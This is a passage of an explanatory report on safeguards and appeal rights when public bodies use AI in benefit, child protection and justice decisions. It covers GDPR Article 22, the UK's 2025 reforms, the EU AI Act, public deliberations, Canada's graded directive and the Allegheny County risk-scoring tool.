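# Safeguards and rights of appeal for AI-assisted public decisions on child protection, vulnerable people, life and death, and court outcomes

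## How AI enters a public decision, and when the law calls the decision automated

Public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort, score and summarise cases, and to recommend what should happen in them. Some of these cases determine whether a child stays with their parents, whether a disabled person receives care, which patient an ambulance reaches first, or whether someone goes to prison. An official, doctor or judge usually still makes the decision, but the software changes what that person sees beforehand, and sometimes whether anyone looks at the case.

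The safeguards come from several bodies of law. Data protection law governs the use of personal information. Administrative law requires public bodies to act lawfully and fairly, and the statutes on benefits, asylum, child protection and criminal justice create their own appeals. In the European Union, the AI Act adds duties for the makers and users of certain AI systems. The best-known protection, the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result, comes from data protection law and covers only decisions in which no human played a real part.

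### One claim from intake to review

Mrs Harker, an invented example, is 54, has epilepsy and depression, and claims a disability benefit from a government department. AI can act on her claim at seven stages.

At intake, software reads Mrs Harker's form and scanned letters and turns them into database entries. If it records her nightly seizures as monthly ones, every later stage starts from a wrong fact. Triage, the first sorting of cases, then determines what the department looks at, who looks at it and how soon. A program puts Mrs Harker in the slow queue. Nobody has refused her anything, but she may now wait months without the money. A language model then condenses eighty pages of her medical records into a one-page summary and leaves out a neurologist's letter. Another model produces a risk score, a number or grade that estimates how likely an event is. Here the event is that a closer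 check would find her claim overstated. In child protection it might be a child's removal from home, and in a criminal court a new offence. Another tool drafts a refusal letter with reasons. At the decision stage, an official sees the summary, the score and the draft, and signs the letter or changes it. If Mrs Harker disputes the result, a second official reviews it, perhaps working from the same summary.

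Later stages do not reliably correct errors made in earlier ones. An official who reads only the summary cannot notice the missing letter, however carefully they read.

Public bodies already use automated systems to make or inform decisions. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), a study of how European courts treat automation, describes police risk scores for repeated gender-based violence, triage tools in immigration and asylum systems, and software that calculates the amount and duration of unemployment benefit.

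### Who took the decision

If the system sends Mrs Harker's refusal without any official opening her file, the decision is solely automated, meaning that it is a decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement. The technology can be simple. The Swedish municipality of Trelleborg, another of Biber's examples, uses rule-based software to process applications for home care and sickness benefit. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *What is ADM* that a system can fall under the rules on automated decisions even if it contains no AI.

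A decision is AI-assisted if an official signs it after receiving the score, summary or draft. Some AI-assisted decisions are also human-dominated, meaning that the outcome rests mainly on the official's own judgement. In such a case, the official reads the original letters, telephones Mrs Harker and treats the score as one item among several. The refusal letter may look the same as one from a colleague who glanced at the score and clicked "approve". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, can lead a careful official to start working like that colleague, even if the software and the rules stay the same.

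In *Decision making machines*, the barristers Lewin and Clapp (2026) divide automated decision-making into decision support, triage and full automation. Triage deserves its own category because software can sort a case unsupervised even when an official later signs the result.

### Four ordinary ways to challenge a decision

A complaint concerns how the department treated Mrs Harker, including the delay and the lost form. It may lead to an apology or a payment, but it normally does not change the refusal. In an internal review, another official in the same department reconsiders the decision and can change it. A merits appeal goes to an independent decision-maker, often a tribunal, which may replace the decision if it finds that the decision was wrong. The tribunal can read the neurologist's letter for itself and find that she qualifies.

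Judicial review is narrower because the court checks only whether the decision was lawful, so a decision that is mistaken on the facts can survive. If the decision was unlawful, the court usually sends the matter back to the department instead of deciding the claim itself. Lewin and Clapp list the duty to give reasons, unlawful delegation and the fettering of discretion as the points where automation tests the traditional grounds of review. An official who cannot explain why the score was high may fail to give adequate reasons. An official who leaves the choice to software may have unlawfully delegated a power that Parliament gave to a person. An official who always follows the score has arguably fettered their discretion by turning it into a fixed rule.

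All four routes exist whether or not AI is used, though some may not be available for a particular decision. The statute governing the decision determines whether there is a merits appeal.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a right specific to automation, the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) identified three conditions that must all be met for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them to a similarly significant degree. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal traits such as health, reliability or behaviour. The refusal of a disability benefit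 easily meets the third condition.

The Court read the article as a ban in principle that applies whether or not anybody invokes it. The ban does not apply when a contract requires the decision, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. For contract and consent, the article guarantees human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a right to contest the decision. Public bodies will mostly rely on legal authorisation, where the article leaves the safeguards to the authorising law. The Court held that such a law must provide at least the same three rights.

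The rules are stricter for special category data, which include health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may use them only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Suitable safeguards are required in both cases. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble, adds that a solely automated measure of this kind should not concern a child.

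Under European regulators' guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is more than "a token gesture" and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, cites these guidelines and an Austrian ruling. In that ruling, the factors that weighed against treating the decision as "solely" automated included training advisers to make independent assessments, routine human scrutiny of the results, record keeping, discussing outcomes with the people concerned and a right to independent review.

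Article 22 remains in force in its original form. The European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

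### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, matters most for how it interprets the word "decision". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman, OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

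If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not demand the explanation the agency held, because the agency had taken no decision. The lender, which had taken the decision, generally would not have the explanation.

The CJEU resolved this by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Until then, it had not been clear that a score could count as a decision, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) observed. The judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, which gave the score a "determining role". Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had also read the term broadly. According to Biber, it found that automated processes at the ride platforms Uber and Ola, including fraud probability scores and the deactivation of drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud,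 were automated decisions.

If Mrs Harker lives in the EU and officials refuse nearly everyone whose score passes a certain mark, a court could follow SCHUFA and treat the score as the decision, even if an official signed the refusal. However, this is not settled for public bodies.

The Court relied partly on the lender's inability to supply the explanation, but a department that runs its own scoring model can supply it. The Court's concern about circumvention would still apply. Someone must also prove how often officials depart from the score, and the department holds those figures. The judgment is of little help where a human dominates the decision, because the score does not then determine the result.

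### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has now replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* regulations (2026) brought the section fully into force on 5 February 2026, and decisions from before that date stay under the old safeguards. The ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) confirms the date. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

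Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A sensible reading is that meaningful involvement requires review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful.

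The old ban has largely gone for ordinary personal data. A public body may now use software alone to take significant decisions if it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides the safeguards. Article 22B keeps a restriction for special category data. Software alone may take a decision that relies even partly on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision, or if a contract or the law provides for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. Mrs Harker's claim falls under this stricter rule because it involves her medical records.

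Article 22C then sets out four safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated, whatever data it uses:

- information: the public body must tell the person about the decision;
- representations: the person can put their side;
- human intervention: the person can have a human at the public body step in;
- contest: the person can dispute the decision.

The police have a parallel set of rules, which cover only decisions with adverse effects. They may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is looser, because their decisions fall outside the rules if the process gives a human an opportunity to influence the outcome, even if nobody uses it.

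What these words mean in practice is still unsettled. The ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and the law firm Wiggin notes in *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* that the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning. Under that meaning, placing Mrs Harker in the slow queue might itself be a decision if the delay hurts her enough. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment*, published in May 2026, reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

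### The EU AI Act's high-risk list

The AI Act approaches the matter from the side of the product. It places duties on those who build and use high-risk systems, including duties on data quality, record keeping and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, and the following bear on public decisions:

- in welfare and health, assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services, ranking emergency calls and triaging emergency patients;
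- in policing, assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim or of offending, judging the reliability of evidence, and profiling during investigations;
- in migration, assessing the risks a traveller poses and helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications;
- in justice, helping judges to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case.

The list does not name child protection, so a tool that scores reports of neglect would be covered only if it counted as a public services system, and it is far from clear that it does. A listed system can also be exempt from high-risk status if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

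These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare department could lawfully run an older scoring system for more than three more years before the Act's high-risk duties apply to it.

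An official's signature does not by itself take a system off this list, which is an advantage over Article 22. But the Act places its duties on providers and users, and although it includes a right to an explanation, it gives Mrs Harker no appeal against the refusal.

### The right that disappears when an official takes part

In the UK, Article 22C gives Mrs Harker all four safeguards if software alone refuses her claim, but none if an official reviews the same score before signing the same refusal and that review counts as meaningful. The AI may have contributed just as much in either case.

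Public bodies have a reason to prefer decisions that a person signs off. Shoosmiths points out that the old ban encouraged organisations to build a human into the process to stay outside Article 22. The 2025 Act removes much of that incentive for ordinary data but keeps it for special category data. Files in child protection, social care, medicine and asylum are full of such data, so the incentive remains where mistakes do the most harm. Adding a human may improve the decision, or it may only change how the law classifies it. When the ICO examined recruitment, many employers described their tools as decision support although there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

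Mrs Harker could argue that the official's signature was a token gesture. To show this, she would need to know how long the official spent on her file, what was on the screen and how often officials override the score. She can request her personal data, which should include the score. But the specific duty to explain the logic of a decision applies only to solely automated decisions, so the department can refuse to explain on the ground that the decision was not solely automated, which is the point she wants to dispute. The omission of the neurologist's letter is even harder to challenge, because a summary can change the outcome without containing any score or prediction about her.

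She keeps some rights under data protection law. If a public body relies on its public task as the basis for using her data, she can object under Article 21, and the body must then stop unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds. Shoosmiths reads this as requiring a human to look at least at the purpose and nature of the practice, though not necessarily at her own case. Since 19 June 2026 UK organisations have also had a duty to handle data protection complaints, but neither an objection nor a complaint obliges anyone to decide her claim again.

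Benefits law gives a claimant the right to appeal to a tribunal on the merits of a decision. A parent whom a council investigates after a high risk score, or a caller whose request for help a triage system ranks too low, may have no such right.

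## Which decisions delegates and citizens want kept in human hands

In discussions about AI in public services held in Ireland, Scotland and England, young delegates, professionals and local residents broadly wanted people to keep control of the decisions that most affect someone's life. They were much less exact about which decisions those are. Members of the public tend to think first about what a decision can do to someone and how well that person can cope with a mistake, whereas data protection law is concerned with how large a part a human played in making the decision.

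### What the gatherings asked for

Two Irish government departments convened a National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence in Dublin on 12 October 2022, seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Forty-one delegates aged 12 to 24 took part. After workshops with experts, they discussed the risks and benefits of AI and what the government should do, then voted on their ideas and agreed twelve recommendations. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence Report* lists "lack of empathy/human judgement" among the delegates' worries about AI in public services. One delegate feared that "one small mistake could affect the lives of a huge amount of people".

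In the appendices, the comment "Some things better left with humans" was about military AI, and the suggestion that AI should assist but not replace people "in certain roles" appears under job losses. Neither remark is the start of a list of decisions for humans only. A delegate asked whether there were any fields in which humans could never be replaced, but the department provides its answer only on request.

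The delegates recommended an ombudsman or regulator to oversee how organisations develop and use AI, but they did not ask for a power to reopen a person's case. An ombudsman might still have helped someone like Mrs Harker, because ombudsmen usually investigate individual complaints.

The University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people from government, health care, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public for its Data and AI Exchange on 26 March 2026. They worked at thirteen tables, each of which proposed three policy actions. According to the university's *Governing the Future* (2026), participants at the tables that discussed public decisions agreed that data analysis should inform such decisions but not produce them, because models cannot fully capture context and values.

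Participants also proposed "explicit limits on categories of decision" that may not depend mainly on automated analysis. The University names no such categories. Its own recommendation is milder, since it calls for frameworks that set out what part data analytics may play in each category of public decision but might not forbid any use. It also recommends mandatory impact assessments and a public register of the tools in use.

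On health, the participants wanted AI to support clinical judgement, with different standards for administrative, diagnostic and interventional uses. They did not settle how much AI should do in surgery. The University recommends clear accountability when an AI-informed clinical decision contributes to harm. It also recommends a review of how Article 22 works in health care, although the UK had replaced that article the month before the event. None of its recommendations would create a right of appeal.

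Residents of Cambridgeshire discussed council services in more detail. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, commissioned the research agency Hopkins Van Mil to run a public dialogue with them. In November 2025, a group of 95 residents spent five days on an online platform considering invented cases, including AI note-taking in social care and software that identifies people at risk of homelessness. Twenty-nine of them then met for a workshop, and 26 residents returned in May 2026 to question the leaders of six real projects.

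ai@cam's interim findings, *Public dialogue on AI in local government*, come closest to a general rule. The residents did not want AI "making decisions that directly affect people's lives", especially the lives of vulnerable people. Taken literally, that would rule out AI decisions on housing, care and much else that a council does. But they saw clear benefits in software that writes up social workers' notes, provided that somebody checks the notes carefully. They were fairly relaxed about AI that assists rather than decides, even with vulnerable clients. That distinction is harder to maintain than it looks, as Mrs Harker's incomplete summary illustrates.

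The residents seem to have seen part of this problem, because they worried about officials leaning on AI's suggestions and wanted councils to protect the time that staff need for exercising judgement. ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026) sets out the safeguards they had listed by the end of the second round. Each use of AI should have a named person responsible for it since, as one resident put it, "you can't hold AI responsible can you". Residents should have accessible ways to challenge decisions, and AI should never prevent them from reaching a human being. They also wanted councils to show that AI works in low-risk areas before using it in more sensitive ones, which suggests that they did not think AI should be permanently ruled out there.

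Neither the Irish delegates nor the University of Edinburgh recommended that only humans make decisions about child protection, the care of vulnerable people, life and death, or court outcomes. Public sector practitioners and researchers at a conference in Cambridge on 19 November 2025 did not recommend this either, although their workshop used a social care scenario. The University of Cambridge's *AI on the Frontline* reports that they stressed planning, guidance, capacity and monitoring.

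### How far such groups speak for the public

Delegates differ from a random sample even before discussion begins. Youth councils and youth organisations nominated the young people at the Irish assembly, a panel chose among the nominees for variety, and guest delegates joined because they had a special interest in the topic. People selected this way are used to speaking up. They also heard from experts and argued with each other before they voted. Their conclusions are good evidence of what interested young people think after some reflection, but not of how many young people in Ireland would agree.

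The groups are also small. Even a random sample of 41 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The event organisers mostly report what "many" or "some" participants thought, without counting them.

A lottery reduces the problem but does not remove it. The National Youth Council of Ireland filled six juries of eight by stratified random selection, which aims to meet quotas for age, region and other characteristics, but it could draw only from people who had applied. *Irish Young People Decode AI* (Murray, 2026) reports that people aged 15 to 17 took 24 of the 48 places, against a target of 12, and that no Traveller or Roma young person took part. Applicants also voted on what the juries should discuss. The options included health care, public services, and youth justice and policing, but the final topics were jobs, education, chatbots, misinformation, the environment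 and regulation. Young people who volunteer to talk about AI are evidently more interested in other topics than in official decisions, so a government that wants their views on child protection will have to ask about it.

Large representative surveys, by contrast, give a fair estimate of how widespread a view is. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed about 3,500 UK residents. Roughly two in three said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology. But survey respondents answer within minutes, usually without hearing about a safeguard's drawbacks or the present system's mistakes. Comfort with AI in general is also different from a view on whether software should help decide where a child lives.

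Deliberation gives participants that missing information, but it may also shape their answers. Experts raised this concern in March 2024 at a seminar held by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which at the time advised the UK prime minister on ethical standards. The Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Seminar* (2024) records the worry that focus groups may educate participants as much as they reveal what people really think. The Cambridgeshire organisers also had a stake, because ai@cam runs the programme that supports the six projects. The residents' views still have value, but these are reasons to pay more attention to their arguments than to how many people held each view.

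### Reasons for keeping a decision human

Five considerations could justify reserving a decision for a human: the decision is irreversible, it uses the state's power to coerce, the person affected depends on the decision-maker, it calls for moral judgement, or the person affected has a claim to be heard by someone answerable. An objection to all five is that people also decide badly. Officials tire, disagree with one another and treat some groups worse than others. The Irish delegates themselves listed fewer human errors and less discrimination among the possible benefits of AI. If software makes fewer mistakes than officials, excluding it may harm the people the rule is meant to protect.

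Software is not necessarily fairer than a human decision-maker. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. But a good reason for keeping a decision human should still have some force even if the software were more accurate.

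Adoption, deportation and the withdrawal of life support are difficult or impossible to undo, so an appeal that succeeds afterwards may be worth little. The first decision therefore needs to be right, which is a reason to leave it to a person only if people get it right more often than AI does. Failing to act can be just as final, as when nobody visits a child in danger. Irreversibility does justify checks before a decision takes effect, such as a second opinion or a pause long enough for an appeal.

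A flaw in an AI model can affect every case that passes through it before anyone notices, while a prejudiced official harms the people on one caseload. The Joint Committee makes this point about AI's speed and scale. But a model's uniform errors are easier to find if somebody looks for them, because a tester can run the same case a thousand times with only the claimant's ethnicity changed, which nobody can do with a social worker.

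A stronger reason to keep some decisions in human hands is that they involve coercive power. When the state removes a child or locks someone up, it uses force against a person who has not agreed to it. It normally needs many people to do so, and each of them can hesitate, ask questions or refuse. Software that decides thousands of cases removes those checks and gives more control to whoever sets its rules. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, spoke of a growing recognition that automating administrative decisions risks enhancing the power of the state. The objection about bias is strong here, because officials have often used coercive powers unfairly and fixed rules can restrain them. Still, concentrating power is dangerous even when the software is accurate, because it can accurately apply a bad rule. Officials can restrain this power only if they are actually able to refuse to follow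 the software's score.

The Cambridgeshire residents' comments about vulnerable people relate most closely to dependence. Someone who relies on the council for daily care cannot go elsewhere, and may be too ill, too young or too frightened to point out that their file is wrong. Someone who visits them can notice what the file leaves out. The Irish delegates also worried that organisations collect too little or too much data on marginalised people. Either could distort a score, because families that have always relied on public services have long records, while those that avoid them have almost none.

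But dependence also leaves people exposed to a careless or hostile official, who may be the only person to see the case. Software that flags neglected cases could be these clients' best protection, and some might prefer it.

 Dependence therefore supports personal contact, an advocate and a review by someone outside the office, whether or not AI is involved.

Moral judgement raises a different problem, because there may be no correct answer to check the software against. How much risk justifies separating a child from a parent, or how long doctors should prolong a life, depends partly on what matters most, and records of past cases can't settle that. Supporters of using AI for these decisions can reply that officials answer such questions inconsistently, and that some of their disagreement comes from mood or chance rather than values.

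The senior judge for civil justice in England and Wales has moved closer to that reply. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, the judge revised an earlier statement that people would never accept machines making emotional or empathetic decisions about their lives. The judge now accepts that some people may prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a decision about child custody or the end of a life. This still leaves open who should choose the values.

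A team that sets the score at which an alert goes off decides how many families the council will investigate needlessly in order to miss fewer children in danger. Officials are inconsistent, so there is a good case for settling this trade-off once, in public, and applying the answer evenly. Their inconsistency does little to justify leaving the decision to a supplier. Software can help establish the facts without also weighing the values, but the two are hard to separate when the software combines them in a single score.

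The claim to be heard by someone answerable depends least on how accurate the machine is. Experts at the Committee's seminar observed that a machine cannot say "sorry" when it gets a decision wrong, and they treated this as a separate issue from whether its decisions are correct. A mother who loses custody of her child may want the person responsible to listen to her, explain the decision and take the blame if it was wrong. A biased official may listen badly, but a lawyer can question that official, a manager can discipline them and a tribunal can overrule them, so human bias calls for more answerability.

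However, having people in charge does not guarantee it. The experts recalled the dispute over England's A-level results in 2020, when officials knew what the grading algorithm would do, chose to use it and then let the blame fall on the algorithm. There is also little research on whether people feel heard in AI-assisted proceedings. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found plenty of attention to efficiency and task performance but too little to fairness, lived experience and procedural legitimacy, meaning whether people can regard the process as fair.

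### A ban or graded safeguards

Coercion and answerability are reasons to keep a person in charge even if the software predicts better. Irreversibility and dependence are mainly reasons to strengthen the checks on whoever decides. A legislature could ban AI from certain decisions, or allow it under safeguards that become stricter as the possible harm grows.

A ban is easy to understand and gives anyone affected by a breach a clear rule to cite. Some young people have asked for one. Murray reports that the Irish jury on chatbots wanted to ban chatbots from giving health advice, while the jury on regulation opposed banning under-16s from using AI.

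A ban on AI in an area such as child protection is hard to define. If it covers only decisions taken by software alone, agencies may be able to avoid it by having a social worker sign each decision. A ban on every use of AI would also rule out translation, the note-taking that Cambridgeshire residents welcomed, and any tool that might find a child whom staff have overlooked. A total ban would be hard to enforce too. At the Committee's seminar, someone suggested that the government does not know all the ways its departments and suppliers already use AI.

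Canada has taken the graded approach. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers federal departments' systems, whether they assist officials or replace them. Before using such a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire about the system and its likely effects, including those on people's rights, health and economic interests. The score places the system at one of four levels.

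| Level | Expected impact | How lasting | Who may take the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | Software or a person |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | Software or a person |
| III | High | Ongoing and difficult to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible | A person |

Other duties, such as expert review, also increase with the level. Departments must tell people about any ways they have to challenge a decision, but the Directive does not create a new right of appeal.

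If Mrs Harker lived in Canada and were refused a federal disability benefit, the system used in the decision might well be classed as Level III, because losing that income could damage her health and finances for a long time. The safeguards would then apply even though an official signed the letter, which is a clear advantage over Article 22.

Grading also has weaknesses. The department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and the questionnaire scores the system rather than each case, so a tool that sorts claims into queues may look harmless on average even if a long wait ruins one claimant. The levels also reflect irreversibility much more than dependence or coercion. The Directive does not cover most of the decisions discussed here, because Canada's provinces run child protection and hospitals, and the courts are outside its scope.

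A law could both forbid software from deciding on its own to remove a child, imprison someone or close a report of abuse, and impose graded duties on every tool that helps a person make those decisions. This would fit the Edinburgh participants' proposal for limits on certain categories of decision alongside impact assessments. The graded duties would matter more in practice, because officials already sign most of these decisions. But even at its highest level, Canada's Directive requires only that a person take the final decision, and an official can still sign after reading only the AI's recommendation.

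## Child protection: risk scores, summaries and the decision to intervene

Since 2016, child protection agencies in parts of the United States have given their staff risk scores for cases, but a person makes every final decision. Researchers have compared decisions made with and without the scores, and in some counties the cases that came with a score were chosen at random. The results are mildly encouraging, but some agencies' summaries overstate them. Language models that write notes and summaries came into use later, and much less evidence about them has been published.

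### From a phone call to a score

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh phones the county hotline about two brothers, aged five and nine, who keep arriving at school hungry and unwashed. A call screener must decide whether to send an investigator (to "screen in" the report) or not (to "screen it out"). Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of physical or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy and parents' drug use, which made up about 82% of all reports after it introduced its scoring tool, according to a summary by its Department of Human Services (DHS), Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

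The tool came into use in August 2016, and Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes it as part of screening. The screener first checks the names in the teacher's report and adds anyone else connected with the household. The software then retrieves the county's records on all of them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) lists the kinds of record the first version used: demographic details, earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, adult and juvenile criminal justice, and behavioural health.

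A statistical model uses these records to estimate how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. Its developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 past reports and 800 available items of information. The software converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering about a twentieth of children ranked by risk.

The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and the screener saw the highest score any child received on either model. In an example from Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, while a younger one scored 7 and 11, so the screener saw 15. The county later dropped the model that predicted new reports because a high score on it could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

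What the screener sees today depends on the children's ages as well as the score. Allegheny County DHS (2024) sets out the rules in a review of research on such tools:

- If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number, and the default is to investigate.
- If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is seven or older, it shows a "low-risk protocol" label, and the default is to screen out.
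- In all other cases, it shows the number and sets no default.

If the brothers score 10, the younger boy's age rules out the low-risk label, so the screener sees the score and decides without a default. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do.

Once the county decides to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. This is a sensible safeguard, because the person who visits the brothers can't mistake a high score for evidence against their parents. But it protects only families the county investigates. If the screener wrongly closes the report, no investigator will visit and notice the mistake.

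### Why removal is a poor substitute for harm

The county's web page says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the county's 2024 review says the model predicts court-ordered removal. These are different events, and which one the model predicts affects which families receive high scores.

Harm to a child leads to removal only if somebody reports the family, the agency investigates and finds grounds for acting, and a judge agrees. Suppose that one child in ten suffers serious harm in each of two neighbourhoods. The agency investigates 60% of the harmed children in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second, and half of those investigations end in removal. The removal rate is then 3% in the first neighbourhood and 1.5% in the second. A model trained on these removals will estimate twice the risk for children in the first neighbourhood, although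 harm is equally common in both.

The score can also help cause the removal it predicts. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and children are usually not removed without one. If the county screens out a low-scoring child who is being beaten, and nobody reports the child again, the records will show no removal and the low score will count as correct. The model's apparent accuracy therefore reveals little about how often the agency wrongly judges children safe.

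The developers of a similar tool in Colorado could reasonably defend predicting removal, because agencies have no reliable record of harm and removal is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in their files. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested that tool against hospital records that its developers had never seen. Among children whose scores staff could not see, those with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. The score therefore carries information about harm, even though it predicts removal.

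The Colorado model ranks cases with an AUC of 0.76. This means that if one child who was later removed and one who was not are picked at random, the model gives the removed child the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The county's tool in Pittsburgh had an AUC of 0.72 in 2019. In Colorado, children with the highest possible score, 20, had a 48% chance of removal within two years, so even they were slightly more likely to stay at home than to be removed. The chance was 14% for a score of 15 and less than 0.5% for a score of 1. Staff could see these percentages on the screen, but they seem to have discussed only the score.

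The Colorado model also leaves out the allegation. A child with no history could therefore receive a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child with a long history could receive a 20 even if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect. High risk also does not mean that another visit would help, because the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. The screener has to use the call and the file to judge what is alleged, whether the law requires an investigation and whether another visit would help.

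### When the screen shows the wrong score

An error in the Pittsburgh tool let researchers see whether screeners do so. After the launch, some database queries returned zeros for families that had records, so screeners saw the wrong score for some reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores. They then examined 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

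At that time, a high enough removal score triggered a "mandatory" investigation, although a supervisor could still approve screening the report out. Staff investigated 66% of the reports with this flag. They evidently recognised some of the tool's mistakes, since the rate was lower where the flag appeared only because of the error, but they still investigated 57% of those reports.

Staff did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The results suggest that they were right to do so, as the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

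De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this happened because the screeners could still open the underlying records, where the missing history was visible, and because they had learned the job before there was a score. The second advantage disappears as those screeners leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. That fits with automation bias, though new staff may have less knowledge of their own to weigh against the score.

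The word "mandatory" was misleading, because staff could override the flag. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the flag set a default, which staff followed in 61% of flagged reports between December 2016 and November 2018. But the county's 2024 review cites interviews in which some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different details to find out.

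These results are old and describe an earlier version of the tool. The county has since corrected the error, changed the model and replaced the mandatory flag with the two protocols. The results are still useful because they show that people can correct a score if they have something else to check it against.

### Racial gaps with and without discretion

Critics of the tool have worried most about race. Black families in the United States face more child protection investigations than white families, so a model that learns from past cases could repeat that disparity. According to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), the Justice Department was reportedly scrutinising the county's tool in 2023, after the Associated Press had found potential problems with bias and transparency. The county replied that the tool seemed to have reduced racial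 disparities and that staff made the final decisions.

Staff discretion did matter. Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' real decisions from 2016 to 2018 with what would have happened if the county had simply investigated every child in the tool's high-risk band. Shortly before they were due to present the study, the county sent them corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran everything:

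| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

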